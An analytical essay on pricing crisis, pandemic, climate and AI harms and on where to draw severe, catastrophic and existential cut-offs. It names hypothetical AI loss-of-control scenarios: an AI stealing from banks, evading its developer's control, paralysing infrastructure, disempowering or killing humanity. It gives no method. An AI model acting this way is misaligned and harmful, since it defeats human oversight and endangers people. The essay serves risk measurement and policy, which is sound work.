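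In 2009, many economists expected American output to return to its pre-crisis trend. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers forecast that it would do so by 2011, as Cerra and Saxena (2017) recount in *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries*. Greg Mankiw doubted this, citing research in which an unexpected fall in output lowers the long-run forecast by at least as much. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that high unemployment tends to fall, and that output grows quickly while it does. In 2014, output was still well below the pre-crisis trend.

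Cerra and Saxena argue that this pattern is normal after all types of recession. Growth returns to its usual rate, or slightly below it, without the period of faster growth that would close the gap. In the first year of recovery, growth was 0.8 percentage points lower than in an average year of expansion if the recession was linked to a banking crisis, and 0.5 points lower if it was not. The IMF (2021) studied about 600 recessions in 115 countries and also found lasting losses, on average, after every type. It attributes such losses to bankruptcies, interrupted schooling and unemployed people who give up looking for work. Larger shocks seem to follow the same pattern. In *Recovery from Economic Disasters*, Ćorić and Škrabić Perić (2020) studied extreme crises over two centuries and found that the average loss passed 26% within a few years and was very persistent.

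There is less evidence for lasting growth losses. Cerra and Saxena cite a study by Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers of 23 advanced economies, in which two-thirds of recessions led to lower trend output, and half of those also led to lower growth. American growth fell from 2.7% a year in 2000–07 to 2.1% in 2010–17, a drop of 0.6 percentage points, which is slightly more than the half-point growth loss above. Economists have attributed the slowdown to an ageing population, weak productivity and debt, as well as the financial crisis.

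These studies find that output had not caught up by the end of the period they examined. They cannot establish that the loss lasts forever, which the formula *x* ÷ (*r* − *g*) assumes. Macrosynergy's *The macroeconomic impact of Basel III*, a summary of research on bank regulation, cites a 2010 estimate by Haldane that the discounted cost of the 2008 crisis was between 90% and 350% of world GDP. A permanent 5% loss would cost about 90% of GDP if the discount rate exceeded the growth rate by 5.6 percentage points, and about 350% if it exceeded it by 1.4.

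Estimates of economic potential can also hide a lasting loss. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) explains that economists often estimate an economy's potential output by smoothing its actual output. If the smoothing includes the poor years after a crisis, the estimate of potential falls towards actual output, and the gap between them closes even though output hasn't recovered. After 2008, economists revised American potential output down in this way. Laeven and Valencia avoid this problem by using only data from before the crisis, although Cerra and Saxena's 2008 study found excessive optimism about growth before financial crises.

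### Estimates of the cost of Covid-19

Early estimates of the pandemic's cost varied widely. The World Economic Forum's *$82 trillion over 5 years?* (2020) reported the Cambridge centre's projections from that May. The projected five-year loss for the United States ranged from $550 billion (0.4% of GDP over the period) to $19.9 trillion (13.6%), and China's ranged from 0.9% to 16.5% of GDP. Andrew Coburn, the centre's chief scientist, stressed that these were projections from plausible scenarios, not forecasts.

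The IMF's estimates of the pandemic's economic loss varied with the period covered and the date of the estimate. In June 2020, its projections implied a loss of over $12 trillion across 2020 and 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *New predictions suggest a deeper recession and a slower recovery* (2020). A year later, the estimate was $15 trillion for 2020–24, measured against pre-pandemic projections, as Derhally (2021) reported in *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says*. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, as saying that the world had lost around $3.3 trillion of output since 2020. That is about 3% of one year's world output, so it may describe a yearly gap instead of a sum over several years. Comparing it directly with the $15 trillion estimate could wrongly suggest that four-fifths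 of the loss had disappeared.

The long-run loss depends on whether output returns to its projected path. *Slow-Healing Scars* (Wingender, 2021) reports that the IMF expected world output in 2024 to be about 3% below pre-pandemic projections. If that gap never closed, the discounted loss would total about a year and a half of output, assuming 3% growth and a 5% discount rate. The $15 trillion estimate is only about 0.13 years of output at the 2025 level. *Permanent Output Losses from the Pandemic* (CFI.co, 2021) distinguishes a permanent loss of output from slower growth afterwards, which would make the total larger still. It also reports an IMF forecast that American GDP in 2024 would be above its pre-pandemic trend, which would make the growth-adjusted loss for that year negative.

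Lost output was also only part of the harm. Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* (2020) reported that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the pandemic's cost to the United States at $16.2 trillion. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion of this, or about 0.42 years of GDP. Premature deaths, valued at $7 million each, added $4.4 trillion, and lasting illness and mental-health problems made up the rest. Growth-adjusted loss counts only lost output, so it would have missed more than half of the total.

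### Climate damage and the retracted *Nature* paper

Climate change is the closest economic precedent for a harm that builds up over decades while the economy keeps growing. Most earlier studies compared each country's output in its warmer and cooler years, and found that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1 to 3%. Bilal and Känzig used the temperature of the whole planet instead. They removed its long-run trend and followed world output per head after unusually warm and cool spells, which natural events such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions help to produce. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a warm spell scaled to 1°C lowered output by up to 14%, with the largest fall after six years (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%). Because such spells fade, Bilal and Känzig converted the result into the effect of a permanent 1°C rise, which lowered output by 22%. For a smaller set of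 countries with data from 1860, the figure was 34%.

Bilal and Känzig then put these results into a growth model in which the world warms by another 2°C by 2100. An earlier version of the work produced the often-quoted loss of 30 to 50% of output by that date, which Harvard Magazine's *What is the Economic Impact of Climate Change on Global GDP?* reported. The January 2026 revision gives 53%, with a confidence interval of 29% to 77%. The model assumes that warming lowers the level of output, not its growth rate, but losses keep adding up as long as temperatures rise. Until 2100, the effect is about the same as making annual growth one percentage point lower.

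Bilal gave the magazine an example in which American GDP would grow from $25 trillion to $112 trillion by 2100 without climate change, and a 50% loss would still leave it at $56 trillion. Bilal and Känzig also estimate that world output per head would already be over 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. If they are right, few people noticed a loss larger than the Great Depression's 15% as it built up over six decades.

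Bilal and Känzig's estimate is about ten times the older ones, mainly because they use global temperature instead of each country's own. They argue that global temperature, especially ocean temperature, predicts droughts, storms and extreme heat much better. But there is only one planet, so the method has few independent observations, and anything else that happened in warm years could distort the result. The estimate held when they controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates. They also assume that the effects of small, temporary temperature changes carry over to large, lasting ones, and they capture adaptation only imperfectly.

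In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published another prominent estimate, "The economic commitment of climate change", in *Nature*. They estimated that climate change would leave world output 19% lower by mid-century, at a cost of $38 trillion a year, and 62% lower by 2100. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (Potsdam Institute, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). *Nature* had judged their corrections too extensive for a correction notice, and they planned to submit a new version for peer review.

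Faulty data for Uzbekistan, which produces roughly a thousandth of world output, greatly inflated the estimated loss. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang recalculated the results with one country missing at a time, the Daily Herald reported. Leaving out any other country made little difference. EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that without Uzbekistan, the loss fell from 62% to 23% by 2100 and from 19% to 6% by 2050. The data had Uzbek output falling by almost 90% in 2000, but Fergana's *Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts* cites World Bank figures with yearly changes between −0.2% and 7.7% over the past 40 years. A small economy could have this much influence because the study used past weather and growth in individual regions to estimate how output responds to the climate, then applied that response to the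 whole world. A false collapse of almost 90% shifts such an estimate much more than thousands of ordinary observations do.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz corrected the data, limited the influence of outliers and allowed for correlation between regions. Their new mid-century estimate was 17%, or $32 trillion a year, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). The new figure is close to their original one and nearly three times what Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang found by dropping Uzbekistan. Christof Schötz, another critic, told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still leaves out many links between distant regions with similar economies. He had argued that the original results were not statistically significant after accounting for such links.

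According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had only just updated its climate scenarios based on the paper when the criticism reached its height. The difference between 6% and 17% is serious for a classification by growth-adjusted loss, because 6% is less than half of the Great Depression's 15% and 17% is above it. An analyst can easily copy Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang's check by leaving out each country or assumption in turn, recalculating the loss, and reporting whether the harm changes class.

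## Setting the cut-offs between severe, catastrophic and existential

A loss of 6% and a loss of 17% fall into different classes only if there is a cut-off between them. Growth-adjusted loss has no agreed cut-offs, but legislators and AI researchers have set cut-offs for similar purposes, nearly always as fixed sums of money or numbers of deaths. Two American states call a harm catastrophic once it passes $1 billion, while the only monetary cut-off anyone has set for existential harm is $550 trillion.

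### The $1 billion line in state law

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers companies that train the largest AI models. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", which the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a crime or cyber attack without meaningful human involvement, or evades the control of its developer or user.

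New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) summarize its history. Neither law counts a fall in share value as a loss of property, so a stock market panic that wiped out $1 trillion of share value would not reach the threshold by itself.

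A billion dollars is about 0.003% of annual American output and 0.0009% of annual world output, or what the world produces in just under five minutes. Most harms that barely cross this line would count as severe in the sense used here, because they would be limited in reach and people would expect to recover.

The line is low because crossing it triggers a duty to report. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report harm from such an incident, and under RAISE it has 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the New York regulator can pass reports on to other authorities, including the attorney general. A low line suits a reporting duty because a needless report does little harm and a missed one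 could do a great deal, but the same line would be a poor guide to which harms threaten civilisation.

The figures for people and money also don't seem to come from a common measure. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the line at 100 people and the same $1 billion. Halving the number of people to 50 doubled the damage the law treats as equivalent to one death or serious injury, from $10 million to $20 million.

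The law's definition differs from growth-adjusted loss in the kind of harm it covers as well as the amount. The law counts damage to property, whereas growth-adjusted loss counts output the economy would otherwise have produced. A frozen payment system, for example, could prevent a lot of trade while leaving every building and bank balance intact. The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a slow reduction in growth would never qualify, however large it became.

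SB 53 also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds describe what a model can do, such as help a novice make a weapon, and companies use them to decide when to add safeguards. They can't be used to classify a harm as severe, catastrophic or existential, because the same capability could lead to a failed attack or to a pandemic.

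### How quickly a fixed sum shrinks

The next table shows what loss in today's economy would be the same share of output as a $1 billion loss in the future.

| Growth per year | Time until the line halves as a share of output | $1 billion in 10 years | $1 billion in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | $744 million | $554 million |
| 10% | 7 years | $386 million | $149 million |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $73 million | $5 million |

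These figures leave out inflation, which makes the cut-off shrink faster relative to the economy. With 3% growth and 3% inflation, it would halve in less than 12 years. After 20 years of 30% annual growth, a harm equivalent to a $5 million loss today, such as a warehouse fire, would legally count as a catastrophe.

California's legislators expected some of the law's terms to become outdated. Gluck reports that the state's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", all of which depend on computing power or revenue. The list does not include "catastrophic risk". New York gives its regulator direct power to make rules, so it might be able to correct a definition more quickly.

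### The scale in the Delphi study

The largest recent attempt to grade AI harms is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey from MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

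For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and experts used the highest level that any of the ten reached. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, has published the full wording. For loss of life and money, the levels are:

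| Level | Loss of life | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an "existential threat to humanity" | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Assuming no new efforts, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyber attacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. With cost-effective efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

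These figures can't be used to estimate the chance of an existential harm, because the same level covers both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity. A $100 billion loss is 0.09% of world output, or about eight hours of production. An expert who gave dangerous capabilities a 20% chance of catastrophe might have had in mind a very expensive cyber attack, extinction, or some mixture. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, states that most frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That judgement is much easier to accept if catastrophe means extinction than if it means losing eight hours of output.

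The wording of the top level adds to the difficulty because it describes a financial loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse to global economic collapse". A loss of that size could well ruin a small country, but the world economy produces that much within a day.

The scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where the severe level ends, and $100 billion, where the catastrophic level begins. Hurricane Maria, which did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, would fall into this gap. In the pilot version, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion when testing revealed that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they didn't raise the top of the severe level. They acknowledge the gap, and also that the cut-offs for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule,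 for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Averages on such a scale can also understate expected loss, because each level up to severe begins at 100 times the loss of the one below it. The five risks that the experts rated highest had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49, about halfway between substantial and severe. If a risk has an 80% chance of causing $10 million of damage, which is substantial, and a 20% chance of causing $1 trillion, its mean score is 3.4. Its expected loss is about $200 billion, twice the minimum for the catastrophic level.

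Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe seem to depend heavily on the cut-off. Saeri and colleagues, who set it at one million deaths, compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set it at about 800 million. Estimates for 2030 in those tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the difference must come from the tournaments' stricter definition, though the participants differed too. Specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues.

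### Apollo's twelve scenarios on one scale

Stix and colleagues separate extinction from lesser disasters, which the Delphi scale does not. They drew 12 scenarios from 130 works, using only passages that explained how events led to the outcome, met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and described the outcome precisely enough to put a price on it. They matched half of the scenarios to existing estimates and made rough calculations for the others.

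Their scale converts each price into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The formula divides the logarithm of the loss by 14.74 and multiplies the result by 100. A loss of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of 9.15 and therefore scores 62, the lower boundary of the "bounded" class. The table applies the formula to all 12 estimates, and its last column gives each estimate as a share of world output in 2025.

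| Scenario | Estimated loss | Score | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from banks | $3 billion | 64 | 0.003% |
| AI-written email makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion | 66 | 0.006% |
| Blackouts across the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | 2% |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | 5% |
| A security system paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | 12% |
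| Biological attack on the scale of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | 13% |
| Shutdown of an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | 90 | 15% |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | 108% |
| Extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | 488% |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyber attack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. For earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, the department used $100 million. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation, to $1.4 billion. If the economy also grew by 2.5% a year over the 14 years, the boundary would need to be about $2 billion to stay at the same share of output. The range they give for the bank theft, their least costly scenario, starts at that figure, so adjusting for growth could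 move the theft to the edge of a lower class.

A logarithmic scale can show a $3 billion theft and the end of humanity on one graph, but it compresses the differences between the largest losses, where the choice of class matters most. A tenfold increase in the loss adds only 6.8 points anywhere on the scale, and doubling any estimate adds two points. The estimated loss from extinction is more than 32 times the loss from a depression, but its score is only ten points higher.

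### Whether one estimate can measure both severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues give separate arguments for using economic loss to measure severity and persistence. For severity, they argue that a disaster costs more when it affects more people or harms them more, and they cite research on power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes. For persistence, they argue that harms that are hard to stop last longer and therefore cost more. Studies of blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises support this link.

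The evidence for both is good within each kind of disaster but weaker for comparisons between kinds, which a single scale needs. The email scenario is a clear example. In the original story, by Critch and Russell, a large part of the population becomes more anxious and distrustful over several years. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues assume that 1% of American adults develop an anxiety disorder, and multiply those 2.74 million people by $2,305 in extra medical costs each year. The result, which they call conservative, leaves out lost work, broken relationships and every country except the United States. On this estimate, a change in how a whole society communicates looks about as bad as a large bank robbery.

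Stix and colleagues use the same number for severity and persistence, the two axes of their graph, because the scenarios contain too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, so the graph has only one dimension. A loss of $1 trillion in one day would appear in the same place as a loss of $1 trillion spread over 20 years. They accept that severity and persistence can differ, but think the two are close to equivalent in these 12 cases.

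Persistence, as defined here, is also too narrow to mark the boundary with existential harm. It covers only the difficulty of stopping the AI system and the process it has set off. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes while they fall, and exclude standing the fallen ones up again. But whether people can ever recover is what separates a catastrophic harm from an existential one. A disaster that ended within an hour but could never be repaired would have low persistence.

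### How extinction came to cost $550 trillion

Stix and colleagues price extinction by averaging two figures. The first, $600 trillion, comes from the American judge Richard Posner, who values each life at $50,000. The second is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that wealth would be worth nothing if everyone were dead. The average is $543.5 trillion, which they round up to set the top of the scale.

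Neither figure measures lost output. The wealth estimate counts existing assets and leaves out the future production that extinction would also end. Posner's $600 trillion at $50,000 per life implies 12 billion lives, but the pandemic estimate in the same table is based on a world population of 8 billion. With 8 billion lives, his method gives $400 trillion and the average falls to about $444 trillion. The price per life matters even more. At the $7 million that Cutler and Summers used for Covid-19, the pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity would cost $14,000 trillion, far above the cut-off for extinction.

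The 12 scenarios can't show whether the boundary between catastrophic and existential is in the right place. All four existential scenarios involve extinction and have the same estimated loss because they use the same calculation. The next largest loss is $120 trillion, for the pandemic. Stix and colleagues could have put the boundary at $150 trillion or $500 trillion without moving any scenario into another class.

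Cases in which people survive without any control over their future would be hard to classify. Two of the four extinction scenarios began as arguments about this loss of control. Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and believes that extinction is its most likely form. Carlsmith describes extinction as one route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues priced both scenarios as extinction, so their graph doesn't show a case in which humanity is disempowered but still alive.

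### The Great Depression as a yardstick

The 15% loss that Stix and colleagues use for a depression has a different problem. It comes from research by Grossman and Meissner on how far world output fell between 1929 and 1932, so it is measured from the 1929 level and leaves out the growth that would otherwise have occurred. Had output instead grown by 3% a year, it would have been 9.3% higher by 1932, making the growth-adjusted loss that year 22%. With 2% growth, the loss would have been 20%.

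The cumulative loss is even larger. Suppose output fell in equal steps to 95%, 90% and 85% of its 1929 level, instead of growing by 3% a year. The three yearly gaps add up to 48% of a year's output at the 1929 level, or about $54 trillion at today's scale. That is more than three times the $16.7 trillion estimated by Stix and colleagues, who note that their figure is very conservative because their scenario describes decades of economic dislocation. On their scale, the correction raises the score only from 90 to 93.

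A 15% growth-adjusted loss is somewhat milder than the Great Depression at its worst, but it is still a useful round number for a very bad year. An analyst who wants to use the Depression itself as a cut-off should set it at about 20% for the worst year, or about half a year of output for the cumulative loss, and state the assumed growth rate.

### Testing the $550 trillion line

Since $550 trillion is about five years of world output, a permanent 10% loss would cross that threshold after about 50 years if output stayed constant, or if the discount rate equalled the growth rate. With 3% growth and no discounting, it would take about 30 years. People would then be more than twice as rich as at the start, though 10% poorer than they would have been without the loss. Calling this an existential catastrophe would make the term meaningless.

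The faster the economy grows, the sooner the $550 trillion cut-off stops working. The next table shows how long it would take for a single year's output to exceed that amount, and for a 15% loss of one year's output to exceed it.

| Growth per year | One year's output passes the line | 15% of one year's output passes the line |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54 years | 118 years |
| 10% | 17 years | 37 years |
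| 20% | 9 years | 19 years |
| 30% | 6 years | 13 years |

At 20% growth, a bad recession in 2045 would rank with human extinction in 2025. Updating the price of extinction as people became richer would slow this, but the permanent 10% loss would still eventually cross the existential cut-off, because the scale adds up losses without limit.

Stix and colleagues meant the line only as an illustration. Most of the scenarios in their table describe a harm over a few years in an economy like today's, where the problem hardly arises.

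### A share of output as the cut-off

Expressing the $550 trillion cut-off as a share of output over a fixed period removes both faults. Over five years, the period Lloyd's uses, it equals 99% of what the world would produce at its 2025 level. A permanent 10% loss stays at 10% on this measure, however long it lasts and however much the economy grows.

For the boundary between severe and catastrophic harm, it helps to see where familiar disasters fall:

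| Event | Loss as a share of five years' output |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack on a payment system (Lloyd's) | 0.5% |
| Covid-19 (IMF estimate from 2021) | about 3% |
| Worst pandemic modelled by Lloyd's | 6.4% |
| Great Depression, counting only 1930–32 | about 9% |
| Death of 10% of humanity, if output fell in proportion | 10% |

A 10% cut-off seems too strict because it would class the Great Depression as only severe. A 5% cut-off would class the Depression and the worst modelled pandemic as catastrophic, but not Covid-19, even though it reached every part of the world and a severe harm is supposed to be limited in reach. A 1% cut-off would add Covid-19 and still leave out the attack on a payment system.

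No single cut-off between severe and catastrophic will satisfy everyone, because both definitions depend on how widely a harm spreads as well as how large it is. A reasonable compromise is to treat a loss above 5% as catastrophic and a loss below 1% as severe at most, unless another measure puts the harm in a higher class. Between 1% and 5%, the analyst has to look at how many countries were affected. At 2025 output, 1% is about $5.6 trillion and 5% is about $28 trillion. The lower figure is 56 times the Delphi scale's threshold for catastrophic harm and 5,600 times the threshold in SB 53. Both percentages are judgements based on a handful of events, and someone who would class Covid-19 as catastrophic without further checks would set the upper cut-off below 5%.

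The way losses are priced matters a lot when these cut-offs are applied to Apollo's scenarios. Priced at $16.7 trillion, the depression scenario is a 3% loss, which leaves its class unclear. Priced at the cumulative loss from the three worst years, it is a loss of about 9%, which is clearly catastrophic.

### Lines based on deaths

Forecasters usually count deaths rather than economic loss. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, hence the figure of 800 million. Grey and Segerie also use 10%, but of people affected, which is a much easier threshold to reach. A pandemic that infected a tenth of the world and killed 1% of those infected would meet their threshold but cause only a hundredth of the deaths the institute's definition requires.

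A line based on the share of people killed doesn't depend on prices or a baseline for growth, and it stays equally strict when the population changes. It also catches harms that output would understate. If a disease killed 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, and output fell only in proportion, the loss over five years would be 1%, at the bottom of the uncertain range above, yet nearly everyone would call 80 million deaths a catastrophe. The actual loss would probably be larger, since Covid-19 cost about 3% while killing a much smaller share of people, but an output line can't reliably replace one based on deaths.

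Neither the Great Depression nor a frozen payment system would come close to a threshold of 800 million deaths. An analyst who used deaths alone would therefore have to class a worldwide depression with ordinary accidents.

### Why no percentage marks existential harm

At the boundary between catastrophic and existential harm, cut-offs based on deaths and on lost output both identify extinction when it happens quickly. If everyone died tomorrow, deaths would reach 100%, and so would the loss of output, unless machines went on producing without people. But the output measure can understate a slow extinction. If output is measured over five years and an AI-caused disaster built up slowly, with humanity dying out at the end of the fourth year, only the fifth year's output would be lost completely. The five-year loss could be as low as 20%, less than in a pandemic that killed 30% of people at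 the start and cut output in proportion.

Lowering the cut-off to catch such cases would also include disasters that people could recover from. Suppose a war destroyed 90% of world output and the survivors then achieved growth of 3% a year. Output would return to its old level after about 78 years. The war would be the worst event in history, but it would still be catastrophic rather than existential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be existential from its first day, even if it reduced output by only 5% or not at all.

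## Checking harms that fall on few or poor people

A world total counts a dollar of lost output the same no matter who loses it. If all 8 billion people shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would lose $1.25 and hardly anyone would notice. The same loss would equal a full year's output for 10 million people who produce $1,000 each. Growth-adjusted loss is identical in both cases because it weighs people by what they produce. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, puts American output per head at about $85,000, so one American counts for as much as 85 of these poorer people.

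### A state of ten million people

Suppose an AI-caused disaster destroys a country that produces $10 billion a year and kills everyone in it. World output falls by 0.009%, the same loss as if an American city of 118,000 people stopped working for a year. This is a tenth of the $100 billion at which the Delphi survey's catastrophic level begins, and far below the 1% cut-off. Yet the disaster fits the definition of a catastrophic harm because it has ended a nation.

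Adjusting for growth hardly helps. Even if the country would have grown by 10% a year for 20 years while the world grew by 3%, it would have ended up with only 0.03% of world output.

Adding deaths to the economic loss makes the total depend on the dollar value assigned to each life. American government agencies use about $10 million. Scaling that figure in proportion to local income reduces it to about $118,000.

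| Value placed on each death | Loss in the first year | Share of one year's world output | Share of five years' world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| $118,000 (scaled to local income) | $1.2 trillion | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| $10 million (US value) | $100 trillion | 90% | 18% |

With cut-offs at 1% and 5% of five years' output, the disaster is at most severe in the first two rows and clearly catastrophic in the third, although the number of dead is the same in every row. The economic data can't determine which row to use, because the choice depends on whether a death should count for less when the victim is poor.

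### What the value of a statistical life measures

The $10 million is a value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price of a particular person's life.

Jones extends the calculation to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country produces per head in a year. The value can exceed a year's output because the payment protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life and people could spread it over many years. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones estimates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. For comparison, Americans gave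 up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he doubts that anyone would call that amount optimal.

The arithmetic fails when the risk or the sum is large. At the same rate, an American would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, which is about 118 years of average output and far more than most people could raise. There may be no amount of money she would accept in return for dying. The value of a statistical life lies between the most she could pay to avoid certain death and the least she would accept to die, and it is a poor guide to either.

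Jones's model gives some idea of the size of the error. In it, a typical person decides how much to spend each year on reducing a one-off 1% risk that AI kills everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A simple approximation gives a best spending level of 40% of GDP, but Jones warns that it isn't valid for sums this large. The full solution is 15.8%. Most of the difference arises because each further dollar buys less safety. The rest arises because people miss each further dollar more as they give up more income. Without that second effect, the answer would be about 21%.

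The result also depends heavily on the price of a life. Halving that price to $5 million lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the price of a life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

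For the destroyed state, both prices in the table are well outside the range where the method works. Even the lower one values the dead at 118 times what they produced in a year, which they could never have paid. The totals are therefore useful for showing how much the choice of price matters, but not for measuring the harm. They also count some income twice, because part of what people pay to stay alive is for the income they expect to enjoy. This hardly matters here, because output is $10 billion and the deaths are valued at $1.2 trillion.

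### The dispute over the IPCC's 1995 assessment

In 1995, climate economists had to choose publicly how to value lives in rich and poor countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second major report, which included a chapter estimating the social cost of global warming. Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported for *New Scientist* that the IPCC's economists valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, based on what people were willing and able to pay to avoid risks of death.

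Governments had to approve a summary of the chapter at a meeting in Geneva that July. Delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries, including Peru according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, vetoed it and called for every life to be given the same value, preferably the higher one. David Pearce, an economist at University College London and one of the chapter's writers, refused to revise it. He thought a common value might be legitimate, but said the IPCC hadn't asked for one and that there was no scientific basis for using the highest value everywhere.

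Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, pointed out that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%. Governments could have concluded that accepting warming was cheaper than stopping it. David Pearce denied that his work was a case for doing nothing and said that averaging the values would barely change the conclusions. But Times Higher Education reported that, according to the revised summary, equal values would have reversed the conclusion.

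Both claims could be true, because there is more than one way to value lives equally. Using the average value of all the deaths in the estimate for each death leaves the total unchanged, while using $1.5 million makes a death in the poorest countries count for 15 times as much as before.

The institute also argued that because developing countries had not caused climate change, it was wrong to value their dead at less for being poor. The same argument applies to any harm whose victims had no part in creating the danger. The institute also complained that the economists had ignored differences in purchasing power, since a dollar buys more in a poor country. That is a fair point about measurement, but even if $1,000 bought three times as much in the destroyed state as in the rest of the world, the loss would still be only about 0.03% of world output.

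The case for local values is stronger than the outcry suggests when a country is planning its own safety spending. If a country with $1,000 of output per head used the American price, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, or 100 years of output, and the government would have to cut food and schools to pay for it. The local value reflects what people would choose to do with the money they have. But someone sorting harms into classes isn't spending the victims' money, and has no reason to treat their inability to pay as a sign that they have lost less.

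A total in money can also hide how many people died. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites estimates of the monetary value of lives lost to climate change that range from $6 billion to $88 billion worldwide, in 1990 dollars. The lower figure could represent 4,000 deaths valued at $1.5 million each or 60,000 valued at $100,000 each.

### Output after the 1918 influenza

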